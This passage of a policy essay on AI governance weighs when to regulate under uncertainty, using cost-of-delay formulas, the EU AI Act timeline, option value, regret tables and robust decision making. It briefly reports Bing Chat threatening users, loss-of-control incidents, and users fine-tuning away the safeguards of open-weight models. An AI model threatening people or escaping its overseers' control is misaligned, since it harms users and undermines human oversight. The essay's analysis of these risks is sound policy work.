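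Effort also matters in everyday supervision. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulated a supervisor that gets more reports of AI risks than it can handle. About 25 a month came from the public, 12 from organised public tests and 5 from experts. The supervisor scored each report by how easily people could run into the problem and how much damage it could do. The score left out effort, although a typical expert report took about four and a half times as much effort to handle as a typical public one. Taking the highest scores first reduced high-impact risks more effectively than taking reports in order of arrival, but it could neglect systemic problems that the public reported and discourage people from reporting them. This neglect is partly a result of the simulation's assumption that experts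 report more damaging problems.

### When the assumptions fail

Many measures are still useful if they come late. If a late measure keeps a share *r* of its benefit, the cost of delay shrinks to *B* × (1 − *r*) × [*F*(*L* + *d*) − *F*(*L*)]. Incident reports, for example, would help officials even after dangerous agents were in wide use. If late reporting keeps half its benefit, its cost of delay on the early view falls from 3.6 to 1.8, and the power to halt moves into first place.

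The formula also fails for harms that have already begun. *F* is then 100% at every date, so the calculated cost of delay is zero, which is plainly wrong for hospitals where the same fault keeps recurring. For these harms, the cost of delay is roughly the harm the measure would prevent each year, multiplied by the years of delay. If a measure addresses both present and future harm, as incident reporting does, its cost of delay should be the sum of this figure and the formula's result for future harm.

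### How long the EU AI Act took

Lead times are easy to underestimate, so it helps to start from how long similar measures have taken. The EU's AI Act is a well-documented case. The table's dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable its research service updated in October 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

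| Date | Step | Time since the proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | – |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices apply | 3 years 9 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply, without fines | 4 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules apply and enforcement starts | 5 years 3 months |
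| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally August 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into products apply (originally August 2027) | 7 years 3 months |

Different parts of the EU AI Act have had very different lead times. The chapter on general-purpose AI was added after the original proposal, but it applied before the high-risk duties that the proposal already contained. Bans can take effect fastest. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a ninth ban, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or material showing child abuse. Legislators adopted it in June 2026, and it took effect about five months later, on 2 December.

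The high-risk duties took longer because they depend on technical standards that show companies how to comply and on national authorities that supervise compliance. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards in May 2023, over a year before the Act became law. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Many countries were also late in setting up their authorities.

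The Commission proposed the postponement in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records the final adoption on 29 June. The new regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. Postponing part of the Act took the EU about eight months, compared with more than three years to pass it.

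The postponement does not produce the missing standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time", though her main complaint is that the high-risk duties are excessive. The production of only one standard in more than three years gives little reason to assume that the rest will be ready by December 2027.

A lead-time estimate should therefore list everything a measure needs before it can work, and use the time the slowest item takes. A British power to halt deployment would need an Act of Parliament, a legal threshold for using the power, and staff who can judge whether a model has crossed it. One country passing a narrow law should be quicker than 27 countries agreeing on a broad one, so the three years in the example are plausible. But if the lead time rose to five years, the loss from a two-year delay on the broad view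 would fall from 1.5 to 1.2 per unit of effort, and incident reporting would rank first. The expected benefit of starting work on the power today would also fall, from 54 units to 48.

Some effects of the EU's delay will outlast it. The EU exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin to apply, as long as their design does not change significantly. A company that first sells a tool for sorting job applications in November 2027 can keep selling new copies for years without meeting the duties. Under the original date, the tool would have had to comply from its first sale. The exemption also gives companies a reason not to improve an old design.

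### When delay means never

In the worked example so far, a late start has only made a measure late. Now suppose that the chance of an international agreement will disappear within two years. A government that waits two years then gets no agreement at all, so delay costs it the whole expected benefit:

cost of delay = *B* × [1 − *F*(*L*)]

On the early view, this is 100 × (1 − 46%) = 54 units, or 5.4 per unit of effort. On the broad view, it is 80 units, or 8.0 per unit of effort. The agreement moves from last place to first on both views.

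Missing the opportunity does more harm on the broad view, because a later arrival date makes the agreement more likely to be ready in time. People who expect AI's effects to come slowly therefore have more to lose if an opportunity is about to disappear, even though they often see less reason to hurry.

The formula also counts the benefit in futures where the effect never arrives. If the broad view includes a 30% chance of that, the loss from delay falls to 100 × (70% − 20%) = 50 units, or 5.0 per unit of effort, so the agreement still ranks first. A bigger problem is that the benefit of 100 assumes the agreement will be secured. If starting now gives only a one in three chance of securing it, the loss from delay falls to 1.8 per unit of effort on the early view and 2.7 on the broad one. The agreement then drops back to last place on the early view but remains first on the broad one.

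Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek common international safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law, and hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue them. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the prime minister is presenting Britain as an honest broker.

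A closing window could justify giving the agreement priority for scarce staff, but it doesn't by itself justify postponing domestic law, because diplomats would negotiate the agreement while other officials drafted the bill. If the two jobs don't need the same people, delaying both domestic measures by two years loses 14.4 units on the early view and frees nobody to work on the agreement. The government might still have reason to wait if it expected an agreement to require it to rewrite the law.

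### Evidence that a window is closing

Advocates have a motive to claim that time is running out, since the claim can move their cause to the top of the list. How sure a leader needs to be that the window will close soon before putting the agreement first depends on their view of arrival dates. If the chance that the window closes within two years is *q*, the expected loss from delaying the agreement on the early view is 5.4*q* + 1.7(1 − *q*) per unit of effort. This exceeds the 3.6 lost by delaying incident reporting only if *q* is above 51%. On the broad view, the agreement comes first if *q* is above about 10%.

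Claims of urgency are common. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls its chapter on Britain's international role "a window of opportunity". CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes analysts who want the two countries to act "before it's too late". In CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham says self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months".

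Burnham's remark is mainly evidence about when dangerous AI will arrive. If that is sooner than people thought, an agreement that takes five years is less likely to be ready in time, which lowers the value of starting it. To show that a window is closing, an advocate needs to name an event that will end the opportunity, give a likely date for the event, and explain why nobody could reopen the opportunity afterwards.

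Britain's G20 presidency ends on a definite date, but that deadline fails the last part of this test because another country will take over and could continue the talks. Britain would lose only its chance to set the agenda, which is worth something but much less than the whole agreement.

A growing number of parties whose consent an agreement needs would be better evidence that a window is closing. If companies in two countries can build the most dangerous models today and companies in six can in 2028, an agreement will be harder to reach. Analysts can count these companies every year. They can also record whether governments are leaving talks or refusing terms they had earlier accepted.

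An opportunity may also narrow without closing. When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, five countries had already tested nuclear weapons, and the treaty allowed them to keep their weapons. If waiting two years similarly reduces the benefit of an AI agreement from 100 to 60, the loss from delay on the early view is 100 × 54% − 60 × 37% = 31.8 units, or 3.2 per unit of effort, which ranks the agreement second. On the broad view, the loss is 3.7 per unit of effort, and the agreement ranks first.

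### Releasing model weights

Releasing an open-weight model closes a window in the strict sense, because nobody can recall the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once people have downloaded them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that users can get around the model's built-in safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples).

Each release closes the window for only one model, so a power to halt that arrives late can still stop the next one. But the delay formula assumes that a measure gives full protection once it is ready, which ignores the models released in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release six powerful open-weight models during a two-year delay, and that each has a 1% chance of later enabling an attack that causes 50 units of harm. The delay then adds 6 × 1% × 50 = 3 units of expected harm. The measure's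 total per unit of effort rises from 2.7 to 3.45 on the early view, just behind incident reporting, and from 1.5 to 2.25 on the broad view, well ahead of it.

Withholding model weights also has drawbacks. In 2024 NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, warned that restrictions could make advanced models less transparent, slow research (including safety research) and drive investment to more permissive countries. A government can reverse a restriction that proves too strict, but the lost research and investment may not return quickly.

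NTIA recommended that the government monitor indicators of risk, compare them with set thresholds, and act when the evidence justifies it. This could work for future models, but a warning from a model's use after release comes too late for that model, so the comparison has to happen before release. *Beyond the Binary* proposes such a system, in which the degree of openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety, but it found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

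Somebody must also be able to carry out the assessment. NTIA acknowledged in 2024 that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks. A government without that capacity should include the time needed to build it in the lead time. Where most of the leading models come from abroad, preventing a dangerous release would usually depend on the developer's own government or on an international agreement.

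## Deciding whether to act, prepare or wait

The cost-of-delay formula leaves out the benefits of waiting. A government that waits may learn that a rule is unnecessary, or how to write a better one. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until such information arrives. Whether option value favours waiting depends on whether a bad rule would be harder to undo than the harm it was meant to prevent, and on whether waiting would produce useful information.

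### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between developing wild land and preserving it, when development is permanent and people will later learn more about what each use is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developed land will yield 10 units in the next period and preserved land either 0 or 16, with equal chances. Preservation is worth 8 on average, so someone who has to settle the matter today would develop and get 10. Someone who preserves the land for now, learns the true figure and then decides will get 10 half the time and 16 the other half, an average of 13. The difference of 3 is the option value. In general,

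option value = E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*])

where *A* and *B* are the payoffs of the two choices and E stands for the average. Option value is never negative, because anyone who receives new information is free to ignore it. In the example, developing today makes sense only if it brings more than 3 extra units in the first period.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In one example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will change permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building today has an expected profit of $600, which passes the usual test of being positive. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental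 Economics* (1997), Fisher showed that the two models are formally equivalent.

The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. For AI, the opportunity to learn is the most doubtful, because a ministry with no right to inspect models could wait two years and learn little.

### A bad rule and a lasting harm

Irreversibility can be a reason to wait or to act. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, considers a policy to cut pollution. Money spent on adopting the policy cannot be recovered, which favours waiting, but pollution does damage that nobody can fully repair, which favours acting.

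In Pindyck's example, a policy costs $2 billion, and the harm per ton of pollution is equally likely to turn out high or low in ten years. Adopting the policy today has a net benefit of $0.5 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. The alternative is to wait ten years and adopt the policy only if the harm proves high. Waiting avoids $1.330 billion in expected policy costs and adds $1.243 billion in expected damage, so it is slightly better. If the pollution clears at 1% a year instead of 2%, the added damage rises to $1.492 billion and acting today is better.

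The margin is so small that being able to repeal the policy could also reverse the answer. On Pindyck's figures, acting today becomes the better choice if repeal after ten years would recover more than about three-quarters of the $2 billion. This is an argument for making early AI rules cheap to undo, for example by including an expiry date.

In this model, waiting becomes more attractive when the range of possible harm widens but the average stays the same. An early policy is no more likely to be a mistake, but it would be a bigger mistake if the harm turned out to be low. A government that waits can still adopt the policy if the harm turns out to be high. That reasoning fails if the worst harm can happen during the wait. A government that waits until year ten can still start cutting pollution, but it is too late to prevent an attack on the power supply in year six.

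Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that in such models the sunk costs of policy often outweigh the irreversibility of environmental damage. That may not hold for AI, where releasing a technology and regulating it can both be hard to undo. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, and a statute can outlive the technology it was written for.

### How quickly a risky technology should spread

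*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a new technology that any sector of the economy can adopt. It improves faster than the old technology but has a 20% chance of proving to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, each sector already using the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. The damage is one to five times the sector's output and grows as the technology improves.

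Society learns by watching. If a disaster is coming at all, it takes 20 years on average to appear, so every quiet year is mildly good news. After *t* quiet years, the chance that a disaster is still to come is

0.2*e*^(−*t*/20) / (0.2*e*^(−*t*/20) + 0.8)

which falls from 20% at the start to 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch once its extra output outweighs the expected loss from being trapped. The table applies their condition to two growth rates for the new technology, with the old one growing at 2% a year.

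| Time without a disaster | Share of sectors that should have switched, growth of 2.6% | Share, growth of 3.8% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 years | 3% | 5% |
| 40 years | 78% | 30% |
| Until all have switched | About 40 years | Almost 60 years |

A technology that improves faster should take longer to spread fully, because its potential damage grows along with its abilities. A short delay also loses little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future.

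Companies in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. So society can keep its option open only if somebody restrains companies, and a government that waits may lose it. As one remedy, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-harm sectors adopt freely while barring high-harm ones from adopting until a set date.

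The 40-year figure depends on assumptions that Acemoglu and Lensman chose for illustration, and they call for caution about their conclusions, so it should not be read as a recommendation. Their model leaves out rules that prevent misuse, and such rules could make faster adoption better. When the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth raises the best rate of adoption instead of lowering it.

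The most important assumption is that people can learn just by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows what changes if people discover harms only by using AI. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 30% chance that it also causes harm of 4 in each. Using it for the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, but reveals whether the harm is real. People can then stop if it is and continue if it isn't, so the second period has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Trying AI is therefore worthwhile, with a total expected value of 0.5. If people couldn't stop after the first period, the total would be −0.4.

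| How people discover harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists may do better to try a little |
| In a laboratory, over time | No change | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists should not change course |

The entries compare each case with one in which nobody can learn anything. An optimist here is someone who, on present evidence, expects AI to do more good than harm.

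The right response to a governance gap depends partly on how much testing can reveal beforehand and whether the decision can be reversed. A laboratory can test at least part of a model's ability to attack a power supply, and releasing the model's weights is irreversible, so the case for holding them back is strong. A hospital can stop using an AI tool that reads medical scans, and some of the tool's faults will show up only with real patients, so a closely monitored trial makes more sense than a ban.

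### The case for acting now

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, dispute the assumption that evidence will arrive if governments wait for it. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, fixed the problems with Bing Chat after it threatened some users in 2023, but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are hard to measure, such as the subtle biases that remain in a model after its developer has trained it not to make openly prejudiced statements. Others have no precedent, and a record without failures does not rule them out. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before the launch that destroyed it. Technology companies also fund or employ many of the researchers who study AI, which gives them influence over what those researchers look for.

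Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific doubt to delay regulation for years. They point out that five of the seventeen signatories of a well-known article calling for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article did not disclose. These ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

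Casper and colleagues' proposal depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, while process rules govern how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to register models or document their risk assessments. Food law has both kinds, since it bans some ingredients (a substantive rule) and requires nutrition labels (a process rule). Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule quickly, because the rule produces the missing evidence.

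They list 15 measures of this kind, including model registration, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By February 2025 the EU had adopted nine of them fully and five partly. Britain had adopted one, by founding its AI Security Institute.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. The article that Casper and colleagues criticise calls for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy, and a reporting duty hardly fits that description. The two sides disagree more about substantive rules, such as a power to halt deployment.

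Casper and colleagues also answer two objections to their list. The first is that the measures would burden developers. They reply that the largest companies have already promised to take the most demanding ones, but this reply is weaker for small developers, who have made no such promises. They also don't measure the cost of the paperwork, which they treat as negligible beside the risks. The second objection is that disclosure would lead to tougher rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded elected politicians, which is how they think evidence-based policy should work.

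Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, goes further and asks for a substantive rule. It says it is time for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also calls for graduated limits on AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. It bases its case on existing evidence, citing the loss-of-control incidents of the past six months and the serious security weaknesses people have found with AI's help.

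A company's request for regulation of its own industry is some evidence that the burden is manageable, although a rule limited to the most advanced models might burden its rivals more. Mandatory testing would also require testers. Microsoft says governments can build on methods that industry has already developed, which would reduce the time needed to prepare but leave officials relying on the companies they are meant to check.

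### The case for waiting

Critics of early regulation can cite many rules that failed. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act, which the US Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping and which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. Winter and Bullock think the US government's hands-off treatment of the early internet looks better in hindsight.

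If California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, had become law, its central definition would have been out of date within months. The bill, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, Winter and Bullock note, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched the best available and had apparently cost less than $6 million.

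An early rule can do great harm that is hard to see. Winter and Bullock blame excessive regulation for making nuclear power uncompetitive, and argue that air pollution from other fuels has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. The prospect of stricter law can also discourage invention. Gans cites research in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

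Early rules may also entrench large companies, because they can afford a compliance department more easily than small ones can. Some of the best evidence comes from privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained relative to smaller firms. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. An AI rule that applied only to the few largest developers would avoid much of this problem, though it might discourage a smaller firm from growing past the threshold.

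Waiting to restrict AI still leaves ways to deal with harm. In a separate paper, Gans finds that tools applied after the event, especially liability, do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it, and a court can judge the case once the facts are known. Liability works well for a faulty scan reader but badly for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, because bankruptcy limits what the company can lose.

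Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to acting on estimates of the risk from highly advanced AI, because no past data exist to check them against. Their objection counts against any policy that needs a precise figure, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, which is roughly what a government does if it makes no preparations.

### Precaution

The opposite instinct is usually called the precautionary principle. In its strongest form, it forbids any activity that might endanger health or safety until somebody proves the activity safe.

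The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance because regulation creates risks too. If a government bans nuclear power, its people may burn more coal, so the principle forbids both the power station and the ban. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give an answer only because people notice some dangers, such as new and vivid ones, and overlook others. A health ministry that blocked every AI diagnostic tool would avoid scandals about faulty software, but some patients might die of diseases that the software would have caught.

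Defenders of precaution mostly reply by narrowing it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner supports choosing the option with the least bad worst case only when the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and could face an unacceptable outcome under the alternatives. Sunstein moved some way towards this view in *Maximin* (2020). He still called the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but accepted that it may make sense when nobody can assign probabilities and the worst case is catastrophic.

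For AI, the dispute is mostly about Gardiner's second condition. Winter and Bullock argue that the benefits of very advanced AI could be as large as the dangers, since it might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They add that a ban in democracies would leave the research to authoritarian states. If they are right, the condition fails for a general ban on development. It might still hold for a rule that delays the release of one model by three months while officials test it, because little of the benefit would be lost.

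The EU uses a milder version, which weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of not regulating. Winter and Bullock accept that this may be compatible with their own approach. In practice, the EU's version is close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis and has the same problem when experts can't agree on the probabilities.

### Building powers before they are needed

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy rules for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well later. Their argument has four premises. AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and might do so within ten years. Nobody knows what such AI systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. A technology with major military uses will need some government oversight. The institutions to provide that oversight take years to build.

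An earlier draft also included the premise that the benefits of transformative AI would probably outweigh its risks. The final version omits it, so a pessimist can accept the argument too.

Winter and Bullock's measures overlap heavily with Casper and colleagues' list. They include reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, secure channels for governments to share information, better security for model weights and higher pay for technical staff. Winter and Bullock would also let a regulator define which models a law covers, so that officials could update a threshold like the one in SB 1047 without a new statute. They want governments to be able to test models before release but take no position on whether testing should be mandatory.

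The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation. They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of improving the most important transition in history would justify its cost many times over. This argument may persuade a finance minister to be generous, but it can't help rank governance gaps, because the same calculation justifies every measure on the list. Governments also run out of skilled staff and parliamentary time long before they run out of money.

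One objection is that officials who have powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected bodies can supervise the officials, and that collecting information and hiring experts leave little room for abuse. This reply is convincing for a reporting duty but less so for a power to halt deployment, which a minister could use against a company for political reasons.

A more serious weakness of preparing is that it takes time. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that preparation may not be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are already appearing. Microsoft would combine acting with preparing by making testing mandatory now and having legislatures authorise stronger measures in advance, up to restrictions on computing power. Those who favour acting and those who favour preparing therefore disagree mainly about which powers should apply immediately.

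### The regret table

A regret table shows how much this choice depends on the arrival date. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out in a given future than the best choice for that future.

Suppose Britain has three ways of dealing with the most capable models. It can *act*, by requiring each one to pass a government test before release. It can *prepare*, by hiring testers, securing access to models and legislating for a power to halt deployment that Parliament would have to activate before use. Or it can *wait*, and keep the current voluntary tests. AI agents that can carry out serious attacks with almost no human help may come into wide use early (within five years), in the middle period (in five to fifteen years) or late (after that, or never). The payoffs are invented, and the regrets are in brackets.

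| Choice | Early arrival | Middle arrival | Late arrival | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act | 70 (0) | 40 (5) | −20 (30) | 30 |
| Prepare | 50 (20) | 45 (0) | 5 (5) | 20 |
| Wait | −80 (150) | 30 (15) | 10 (0) | 150 |

Acting has a negative payoff if arrival is late, because the country will have restricted useful models for years for little benefit. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that option is preparing, which has a largest regret of 20.

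Someone willing to use probabilities can calculate expected values. If early arrival has a chance of *p* and the other two periods share the rest equally, the expected values are

- act: 10 + 60*p*
- prepare: 25 + 25*p*
- wait: 20 − 100*p*

Acting scores higher than preparing when *p* exceeds 15/35, or about 43%. The two officials from the discussion of lead times put the chance of arrival within five years at 46% and 20%. The first should act, since acting scores slightly higher than preparing (37.6 against 36.5), and the second should prepare, since preparing scores 30 and acting 22. Waiting never scores highest when the remaining probability is split equally. Even if all of it goes to late arrival, waiting scores highest only when *p* is below about 4%.

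The table assumes that preparation works, but it might not. The testers may still be waiting for security clearance when the dangerous agents appear, or Parliament may argue for a year about activating the power. British officials spent years preparing for a flu pandemic and then faced a different virus. If preparing yields −10 in the early case instead of 50, its largest regret rises to 80. Acting, with a largest regret of 30, is then the minimax regret choice. Acting also has the highest expected value once the chance of early arrival exceeds about 16%, so the second official should also act.

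If preparation might fail, its average payoff in the early case lies between 50 and −10. Applying minimax regret to that average favours acting over preparing once the chance of failure exceeds one in six. The official who puts early arrival at 20% and uses expected value would keep preparing until that chance exceeded two in three.

A known flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody wants can change the result. Suppose an adviser proposes a total ban on new models, with payoffs of 90, −40 and −100. The ban is the worst choice in two of the three futures, but it raises the best early payoff from 70 to 90. Adding it to the original table increases the largest regret from preparing from 20 to 40, while the largest regret from acting stays at 30. The rule now picks acting, although the payoffs from acting and preparing are unchanged. An official who wanted a particular answer could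 get it by choosing which extreme options to include.

Minimax regret also ignores probabilities, so it would give early arrival the same weight even if its chance were one in a thousand. A rule based only on the worst payoff, such as Gardiner's, gives a different answer again. It favours preparing even when preparation fails in the early case, because the worst payoff from preparing is then −10, compared with −20 from acting if arrival is late. When the rules disagree, the government should report the disagreement and explain why it prefers one rule.

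### Running the exercise over many futures

Three futures are easy to follow but leave out most of what could happen. Robust decision making, a method developed at the American research organisation RAND, extends the exercise to hundreds or thousands of futures. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast it with analysis that starts from a single best estimate of the future. Analysts begin with a plan and a computer model of what the plan might achieve. They run the model under many combinations of assumptions and look for conditions shared by the cases where the plan fails. Then they revise the plan to deal with those conditions and run the model again. They are looking for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well in all the futures people consider plausible.

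RAND used the method with a water agency in Southern California that had a long-term plan to recycle more water and store more underground. The plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: rainfall fell sharply, climate change cut imported supplies more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could look for ways to protect itself against that combination without first agreeing how likely it was. Lempert (2025) explains in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the method aims at better decisions, and that the search for better predictions can hinder this.

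The regret table can serve as a small version of this analysis. The next table varies the chance that AI's effects arrive early and the chance that preparation fails if they do, and shows where preparing has a higher expected value than acting.

| Chance of early arrival | Preparing beats acting if the chance that it fails is |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | Anything up to 100% |
| 20% | Below 67% |
| 30% | Below 25% |
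| 40% | Below 4% |
| 50% | Never |

Two officials who disagree about arrival dates can both use this table. If one says 20% and the other 30%, they will agree to prepare as long as both think preparation has less than a 25% chance of failing. They can investigate the chance of failure more easily than the arrival date, for example by asking how long the AI Security Institute takes to fill a post.

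A real application would vary many more assumptions, including the payoffs, the quality of the testing law and how other countries respond. Its results would still depend on which possibilities the analysts included. For example, testing Britain's pandemic plans against a thousand versions of influenza would not have shown how well they would work against a coronavirus. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several models and involving decision-makers and the public in the analysis, which should make such omissions less likely.

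Researchers have proposed robust decision making for AI governance several times, but they have mostly argued for the method without applying it to a real choice such as a licensing law. One obstacle is that nobody has a well-tested model of how an AI law would affect developers or attackers, whereas water agencies have such models for rivers and rainfall.

Governments have made more use of scenario planning, a simpler related method that works with a handful of written futures. The British government's science office (GO-Science) first developed a set of AI scenarios in 2023 and published a new edition, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. A department could use such a set without any modelling, by writing down how its proposed measure would perform in each scenario and what would make it fail.

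## Choosing measures and dividing effort between early and late arrival

Some measures are useful whenever AI's effects arrive, so a government can adopt them without settling when that will be. The usual suggestions are the capacity to evaluate models, incident reporting, and better security at AI companies. The government must then divide its remaining effort between work that helps mainly if the effects come soon and work that helps mainly if they come late.

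### "No regret" measures

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew up a list of such measures in his newsletter. In *Import AI 405* (2025), he described four actions as "no regret":

- building up independent organisations that measure and evaluate AI
- getting governments to monitor the economy for changes that AI causes
- investing in chip manufacturing, electricity generation and the like
- investing more in the security of the leading AI developers

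He thought these would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. But he worried that it might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and said his list would then "almost certainly not" be sufficient.

Clark expected people to regret the stronger options if AI came late. Very strict security would make life miserable for staff at AI companies and slow their work, and the companies might later abandon it. Mandatory testing before release would add friction and could provoke a backlash like the one against California's SB 1047. Dramatic public warnings about a particular misuse could persuade policymakers, but they could also give criminals ideas, and people might ignore later warnings if nothing happened.

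Microsoft called for mandatory testing 21 months after Clark listed mandatory testing among the actions people might regret. A measure that looks excessive when people expect late arrival may look modest a year or two later, so a list of "no regret" measures needs a date.

The phrase is also too strong. Clark means that the actions are worth taking in every future he considers, but in the regret table a choice is free of regret only if no alternative would have done better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has ten people who can test AI models. Voluntary tests would yield 10 units of benefit whether AI's effects came early or late. Using the same people to enforce mandatory tests would yield 40 units if the effects came early and −5 if they came late. Voluntary testing is worthwhile in both cases, but choosing it means a regret of 30 if the effects come early. "Low regret"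 would be more accurate, though even that depends on what the staff would otherwise be doing.

Investment in chips and electricity is the hardest measure to justify on safety grounds. Factories and power stations take years to build, so they would do little to prepare a country for AI that arrives in 2027. More computing power could also help companies build dangerous models sooner, which would leave less time for every other measure. A government might still want the investment for economic reasons, but it should not count the money as spending on safety.

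Security is low-regret only up to a point. Stopping ordinary criminals from stealing model weights is worth the money at almost any arrival date, but Clark himself doubts that the strictest security is. Evaluation costs a modest amount of money, and its larger drawback is that it occupies people who could otherwise be enforcing rules or protecting networks. Incident reporting, which Clark's list leaves out, is probably the lowest-regret measure because it deals with faults that are already happening. Its main drawback is the time officials spend reading reports, so a duty that brings in more reports than they can read would be wasteful.

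### Resilience and its limits

*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* summarises a short guide that Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé developed with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. They say governments can make society more resilient by reducing its vulnerabilities, limiting how far a harm spreads, and keeping the capacity to adapt as knowledge improves. They advise against relying only on predictions of how likely and severe a harm is.

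AI policy can arguably learn a lot from other fields, where regulators and companies have had decades to develop ways of managing risk. Electricity grid operators keep spare generating capacity so that the loss of one power station need not cause a blackout. Automatic switches cut off a faulty section before the fault can spread, and after a serious failure, engineers investigate and change the operating rules. Banks similarly hold capital to absorb losses, face limits on how much they may lend to one borrower, and undergo regular stress tests that show regulators where to tighten the rules.

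A health service could apply the same ideas to AI that reads medical scans. It could keep enough radiologists to read urgent scans without the software, use different models in different regions so that one fault doesn't affect every hospital, and write contracts that let it switch supplier quickly. But spare radiologists cost money every year, and two models are harder to maintain than one.

Resilience measures are attractive when dates are uncertain because many of them work whatever causes the disruption. A hospital's backup generator is as useful in a storm as in an AI-assisted attack, so the money spent on it isn't wasted if the attack comes in thirty years or never. Resilience measures also protect against scenarios that nobody anticipated.

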